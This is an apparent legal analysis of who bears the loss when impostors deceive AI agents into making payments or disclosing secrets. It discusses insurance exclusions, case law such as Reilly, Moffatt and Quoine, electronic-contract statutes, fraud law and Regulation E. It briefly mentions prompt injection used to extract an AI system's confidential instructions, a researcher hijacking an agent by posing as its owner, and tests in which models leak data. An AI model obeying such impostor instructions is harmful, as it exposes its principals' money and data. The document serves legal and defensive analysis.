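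The same definition can help the company when it appears in an exclusion. American Tooling's policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person having the authority to enter" its computer system. Travelers argued that the exclusion applied because the treasurer had typed in the criminal's account number. Moore rejected the argument because the policy did not count instructions to a computer as data. If an AI delegate had entered the number, the company would have a simpler answer, since no natural person typed it.

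The clause with the higher limit may also become easier to claim under. If a delegate makes a payment overnight, the company can argue that the money left without its knowledge or consent. The insurer would reply that the company consented by giving the delegate access, or that the delegate's knowledge counts as the company's. A company can avoid this dispute by asking its insurer to state in the policy that social engineering cover includes payments made by its AI delegates.

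### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions (which covers professional mistakes), and fiduciary liability policies.

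These are all liability policies, which pay when somebody else makes a claim against the company. A company that loses $18,000 to a false supplier would claim under its crime policy instead, so these exclusions do not affect that claim. They matter more if the delegate discloses information. Customers whose details it sent to an impostor might sue the company for invasion of privacy, and shareholders might sue the directors for giving the delegate access. The exclusions could leave those lawsuits uninsured even if the company has cover for stolen payments.

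### The employee who paid

Insurance limits and exclusions leave some companies with large losses, and a few have tried to recover the money from their own staff. Patricia Reilly was a credit controller at Peebles Media Group, a Glasgow publisher, where she mainly chased unpaid bills. In October 2015, while the managing director, Yvonne Bremner, was traveling to Tenerife, Reilly received an email in Bremner's name with a request to pay £24,800 to "Power Counsulting LTD".

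Reilly could not find that name in the official register of companies, so she emailed a list of four similar names to the impostor, who picked an address from it. She also left Bremner a voicemail about a payment, without mentioning the email, and Bremner did not call back.

Reilly's line manager made the first payment and then went on holiday too. Reilly made the other three herself, using the line manager's login and a PIN the line manager confirmed by text. She clicked past a warning from the bank about fraudulent emails that seem to come from directors. The bank's relationship manager told her she was not an authorized user, but did not tell her to stop. When the bank's fraud team flagged a payment the next day, the relationship manager released the money after Reilly confirmed she had made it.

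The four payments totalled £193,250, of which the bank recovered about £85,000. Peebles dismissed Reilly, demoted the line manager and sued Reilly for the remaining £107,984. The case was the first reported in the UK about an employee's contractual duties over phishing emails, according to SCL's *Employees' Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020).

In *Peebles Media Group Ltd v Patricia Reilly*, Summers (2019) accepted that employees owe their employer a duty of reasonable skill and care, and that an employer can in principle sue for a breach. But he found that Reilly had not breached this duty by believing the emails or making the payments. Her superior had processed the first payment and ignored the same warning. Reilly was alone, inexperienced and following what she took to be her boss's orders.

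He did find that Reilly committed one breach, by moving money between company accounts to fund the last payments when nobody had asked her to. She still owed nothing, because the fraud was not a natural consequence of moving the money. Summers also thought that if she had asked for permission, she would have emailed the impostor, who would have agreed. An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2021, according to Lindsays' *Whaling fraud*.

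Summers was generous to Reilly about the warning, which he admitted could have been written for this fraud. He doubted that reading it would have changed anything, because both people she might have asked were away. But the warning advised anyone who suspected fraud to contact the bank's account manager, and Reilly phoned the bank's relationship manager that morning about a technical problem.

### FACC and its former executives

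FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost €54 million to fraudsters posing as executives. It announced the fraud in January 2016 and dismissed its finance chief and then its chief executive, Walter Stephan. It accused both of failing to set up adequate controls and sued them for €10 million, later raising the claim to €43 million. A court dismissed the case against the finance chief and then rejected the claim against Stephan, finding that he had not neglected his supervisory duties, according to Reuters' *Austrian court rejects FACC lawsuit against ex-CEO in cyber fraud case*.

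FACC had more success recovering the stolen money. Chinese authorities froze about €10.8 million in early 2016, and the company got it back in 2025, as it reported in *Fake President Incident*.

Neither executive was liable merely because the company was defrauded. The SEC took a similar view of the nine companies whose written controls failed. But a director who gave an AI delegate unlimited access to the company's bank account would be harder to defend than Stephan, because the director would have chosen the arrangement and a payment limit would have been an obvious precaution.

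### When the deceived party has nothing to lose

An employer gains little money by suing a clerk, even if it wins. The threat of dismissal is more realistic and gives the clerk a reason to be careful. Reilly lost her job, could not earn a living for four years and feared losing her home, according to the BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam*. But fear of dismissal can also make a clerk hide a mistake. A company that replaces the clerk with an AI delegate loses a person who has her own reasons to refuse a suspicious order.

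A company that replaces an employee with an AI delegate also loses an independent witness. Reilly secretly recorded her disciplinary hearing with a phone in her bag. Bremner had deleted the voicemail, but the transcript of the hearing preserved her account of it. A delegate has no reason to keep evidence for its own defense. Its records belong to the company or the vendor, and either might want them gone. The company can protect itself by sending a copy to storage that neither the delegate nor the vendor can alter.

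The vendor has assets and a reputation, so making it pay could restore some of the missing deterrent. But standard software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude indirect losses. If a delegate costs $2,000 a month and sends $90,000 to an impostor, the company could recover at most $24,000 under such a limit. To recover anything, it would have to prove that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor never promised that the delegate could recognize impostors.

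An insurer that pays the claim and then pursues the vendor in the company's name normally faces the same liability limit. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability limit for payments that go to someone outside a fixed payee list or exceed a set amount. Vendors could reasonably accept this because they control whether their software enforces those rules. They are much less likely to guarantee that a delegate will never be deceived.

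## How the law treats a payment or disclosure made by a deceived AI delegate

When Don Hinds Ford's office manager wired money to a hacker, nobody doubted that the dealer had made the payment. Legislators and judges have left little room for a principal to argue that an AI delegate acted by itself when it sent money. But as of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who bears the loss when an impostor deceives an AI delegate. Lawyers have to predict the outcome from laws on electronic contracts, a few cases about simpler software, and fraud and banking rules written with people in mind.

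### Whose act it is

The main US law on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but the Act's official comments describe it as a tool of the person using it.

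Under section 9, an electronic message is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments, includes the acts of the person's software. If a company's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, the company has ordered them. Section 14, as enacted in the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets two programs form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The comments explain that the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines.

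The drafters had in mind software that stays within preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that learn and left courts free to adapt the definition. A company might argue that a language model is too unpredictable to be its tool. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because otherwise companies could disown bad purchases by choosing erratic software.

Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) does not attribute a criminal's email to the supplier he impersonates, because the supplier did not write it. UETA excludes wire transfers, so Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code still determines whether a bank owes a refund.

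### Errors and unexpected orders

Section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, offers little help to the principal of a deceived delegate. It lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This protects a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100, but not a company whose own software made the mistake.

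Section 10 also covers messages that change in transit. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting changes, such as a callback, and only one followed it, that party can disregard a change the other would have caught by following it. Suppose a hacker alters the account number on a supplier's invoice before it reaches the buyer, and the buyer's delegate skips the agreed call. If the supplier followed the procedure, it could disregard the altered invoice and demand its money. The rule may not apply to an email that the criminal wrote himself, because the supplier never sent a message for him to change.

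UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that rents a delegate from a vendor would usually fit this description better than the vendor.

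Under Article 7, a company cannot disown an action merely because it was unexpected. Article 8, an optional provision, allows it to do so if it could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. The guide applies this exception to interference by third parties, which could include an impostor's lies.

Suppose someone impersonating a company's chief executive persuades its AI delegate to order $50,000 of servers from an honest dealer. If the company regularly buys servers, the dealer has no reason for suspicion and can rely on the order. The company has a better case against being held to the order if it had never spent more than $2,000 with the dealer and the delegate asked for delivery to a storage unit. It must still show that it could not have expected such an order, which becomes harder as researchers publish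 more tests in which impostors deceive AI agents.

Companies can also settle such questions in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Their May version was a working draft that the institute had not approved.

### An airline's chatbot: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

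Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

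In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

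The ruling does not bind other courts, and nobody had deceived the airline's chatbot, but the same reasoning would help a buyer misled by a deceived AI delegate. For example, a buyer might call a supplier's number on file and reach an AI delegate that has read false bank details in a hacked mailbox. If the delegate confirms those details, the buyer could claim that the supplier negligently gave out false information. Because Rivers considered how careful the airline had been, the supplier might defend itself by showing that it had taken sensible precautions, such as letting the delegate confirm accounts only from a protected record.

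### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v. B2C2*

Even if an order is clearly the company's act, a court in a common law country can sometimes set aside the contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. When software makes the contract, the court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017, after an oversight during a password change, its software could no longer obtain outside prices, and few orders remained on the exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its own software to default to a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when it lacked market data. Quoine's system then automatically bought ether for two customers at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

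In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid. Because the software on both sides was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the judges examined what B2C2's programmer had known. They considered his knowledge up to the moment of each trade, so that nobody could discover a mistake and leave a program running to exploit it. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and had not foreseen the breakdown.

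The majority also wrote that if one person's lie leads a buyer to accept an innocent seller's offer, the lie does not undo the sale. That situation is much like impersonation, and on this view the dealer who sold servers to the deceived delegate could keep the money.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. He asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades occurred. When B2C2 saw the trades the next morning, it immediately wrote to Quoine about a "major" breakdown. His approach would help a company whose delegate makes an absurd purchase, if the company acts before anyone else relies on the sale. The majority's approach is more predictable for honest sellers.

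Neither approach was designed for a language model, which can respond differently to the same input and whose developer knows nothing about a particular invoice. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person used it, but left the matter to judges. Whoever wrote a delegate's instructions may be the closest equivalent to B2C2's programmer.

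The delegate's records make it harder to decide what the dealer knew. Suppose the delegate notes that the server order looks fraudulent but accepts it, and no employee reads the note. If the court finds that the dealer did not know, companies have a reason to leave such notes unread, as 1st Advantage did with its mismatch reports.

### Why a delegate is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under that definition, both sides must consent and the principal must have control over the agent. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent, and the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of its user. *AI and Agency Law*, a law firm's note, reaches the same conclusion for the UK.

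*Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of Kolt's article, describes this as the apparent consensus but notes that scholars disagree. It suggests that the case for applying agency law could strengthen as software becomes more autonomous. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer to use agency law as a list of harms to avoid. They would prevent many of those harms through technical limits on what the software can do, because they regard incentives and penalties as the wrong tools for software.

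The question matters most when a delegate exceeds its instructions. A human agent can bind his principal through actual authority, which the principal gave him, or apparent authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that apparent authority exists only when the principal's own words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may order new products. Strictly speaking, her word is not enough unless the bar has done something to support it, such as putting her in charge of ordering. Similarly, an impostor does not acquire a company's authority by claiming to be its chief executive.

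If a clerk who may spend up to $10,000 orders $50,000 of servers from a dealer, his company can refuse to pay unless it made him look authorized to spend that much. If an AI delegate placed the order, the company might not have this defense, because the order would count as the company's own act. The company could therefore be bound by its software's order when it would not be bound by its clerk's. A court could avoid this odd result by asking whether the dealer reasonably believed that the company wanted the servers, which is close to the test for apparent authority.

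*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says it is uncertain how agency law will adapt, and proposes giving agents a verifiable record of their authority, like a signed mandate. A company can also tell its regular suppliers what its delegate may order. A dealer who knew about the $10,000 limit could hardly claim to have relied on the delegate's authority to place a $50,000 order.

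### Whether a machine can be deceived

In England, a criminal who lied only to software could once seriously argue that he had deceived nobody. The offense of obtaining property by deception, under the Theft Act 1968, required a deceived victim, and a judge had explained in 1903 that to deceive is to make a man believe something false. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), the High Court still accepted that, according to prevailing opinion, a machine could not be deceived in law.

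The Fraud Act 2006 replaced that offense. A person now commits fraud if he dishonestly makes a false representation and intends to gain by it or cause someone a loss, whether or not anyone believes him. Section 2(5) covers representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications "with or without human intervention". A criminal who knowingly sends a false invoice to an AI delegate therefore commits fraud even if the delegate rejects it.

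A victim may also be able to sue for deceit. In *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), a company ordered cars using a discount code its customers were not entitled to. The English judge saw no objection in principle to treating a lie told to Renault's ordering system as a lie told to Renault.

The US wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money through false statements sent by wire, including email. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone relied on the lie, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Neder v. United States* (1999). They do have to show that it was material, meaning capable of influencing the decision it was aimed at. The defense that software makes no decisions looks weak, because the defendant wanted a company's money and told a lie that could make the company pay.

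In a related case, prosecutors in New York accused two brothers of taking $25 million in cryptocurrency from traders who used automated programs. As part of the scheme, the brothers allegedly sent a false digital signature to other software. A trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree.

Even a conviction would not make a bank or supplier share the company's loss.

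### Consumers and Regulation E

American consumers have more protection than companies. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card payments, ACH transfers and many payment apps, but generally not wire transfers. The bank bears most of the loss if someone else makes a transfer without the consumer's actual authority and the consumer does not benefit. When a thief uses a lost card or stolen code, a consumer who reports the loss or theft within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50, and one who takes longer loses up to $500, even if he was careless. He can lose more if he does not report a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it.

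The protection does not normally apply if the consumer gave the other person the card or code. According to the official commentary, someone who gives a relative access to his account is liable for whatever the relative does with it, even against his instructions, until he tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's transfers. A consumer who is tricked into revealing his password has not "given" it to the thief in this sense, so he is still protected. But the rule does not protect a consumer who is tricked into sending the money himself, because he made the transfer.

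No court appears to have decided whether giving an AI agent access amounts to authorizing everything it does. A bank could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer made the transfer. It could also compare the agent, or the company that runs it, to the relative who exceeded his instructions. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, so that comparison fits the company better than the software. The consumer could reply that the impostor, who never had authority to make the transfer, made it by manipulating the agent.

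The consumer's argument is strongest if the criminal took control of the agent, as the researcher who posed as Ash's owner did, because such a criminal resembles a thief with a stolen password. If the criminal only sent a false invoice and the agent paid it as part of its normal work, the case is closer to that of a consumer who was tricked into paying. Two consumers who lost the same amount through the same agent could therefore get different results.

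### Secrets that a delegate gives away

If a deceived delegate discloses a customer list, there is no payment for a bank to return, but the company may be able to sue whoever obtained the list. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act prohibits acquiring it by improper means, including misrepresentation. The lie therefore helps the company's claim against the impostor, whereas in *Curry v. Schletter* a similar lie did not excuse the employer from its duties to its staff.

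A price limit may also qualify, but suing over it is rarely worthwhile. If a supplier tricks a delegate into revealing its limit and then charges $95 more for each of 100 laptops, the company loses $9,500, which is probably less than a lawsuit would cost.

The company may find it hardest to prove that it took reasonable measures, though these do not have to be perfect. If it limited which records the delegate could read and who could receive them, it has a good argument. If it relied on an instruction to keep the list confidential, the defendant could cite the ClawSafety tests and argue that no sensible owner would trust a model to follow it.

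A related dispute reached a federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for doctors, alleged that a competitor had gained access with someone else's medical identification number and used prompt injection to extract the system's confidential instructions. The alleged conduct combines a false identity with an attempt to get secrets directly from an AI system.

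The company must also show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the information was obtained by deception. If the impostor sells the customer list to a competitor who reasonably believes the list is legitimate, the company may have no claim over the competitor's use of it before the competitor learns the truth.

### One $50,000 payment

Suppose an American company owes a supplier $50,000 for goods it has received. A criminal posing as the supplier emails a new account number, and the company's AI delegate wires the money there without first calling the supplier to confirm the change. The company had allowed the delegate to pay invoices of up to $60,000. Its bank followed a reasonable security procedure, the supplier was not careless, and nobody recovers the money.

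The payment counts as the company's own act. The supplier has received nothing, so the company still owes it $50,000. The company's bank carried out an authorized payment and owes no refund under Article 4A. The receiving bank could rely on the account number unless it actually knew that the account belonged to someone else. The criminal has committed wire fraud, but the company cannot find him. The company ends up paying $100,000 for $50,000 of goods, and its contract with the delegate's vendor probably limits what it can recover from the vendor. Without insurance, it bears nearly all of the loss.

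Changing one or two of these assumptions can move the loss to someone else:

| Changed assumption | Who probably bears the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| The supplier was 40 percent at fault, and the court divides the loss under the imposter rule | The company bears $30,000 and the supplier $20,000 |
| The company called the number on file, and the supplier's delegate confirmed the false account | The supplier |
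| The company's bank had accepted a binding limit of $20,000 per payment | The company's bank |
| A false chief executive had the delegate buy servers from an honest dealer and ship them to the criminal | The company |
| The payer was a consumer using ACH, and the court finds that the impostor made the transfer | The consumer's bank, except for up to $50 if he reports it promptly |
| The payer was a consumer using ACH, and the court finds that the consumer made the transfer through his agent | The consumer |

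The company controls the bank limit most directly, because it can agree on one before giving the delegate access. It cannot control whether the supplier is careless or what the supplier's delegate says by phone.

In the business cases, the result would probably be the same if the deceived delegate were an employee. The consumer cases are less certain because Regulation E distinguishes between transfers a consumer makes and transfers another person makes, and a transfer made by an AI agent does not clearly fit either category.
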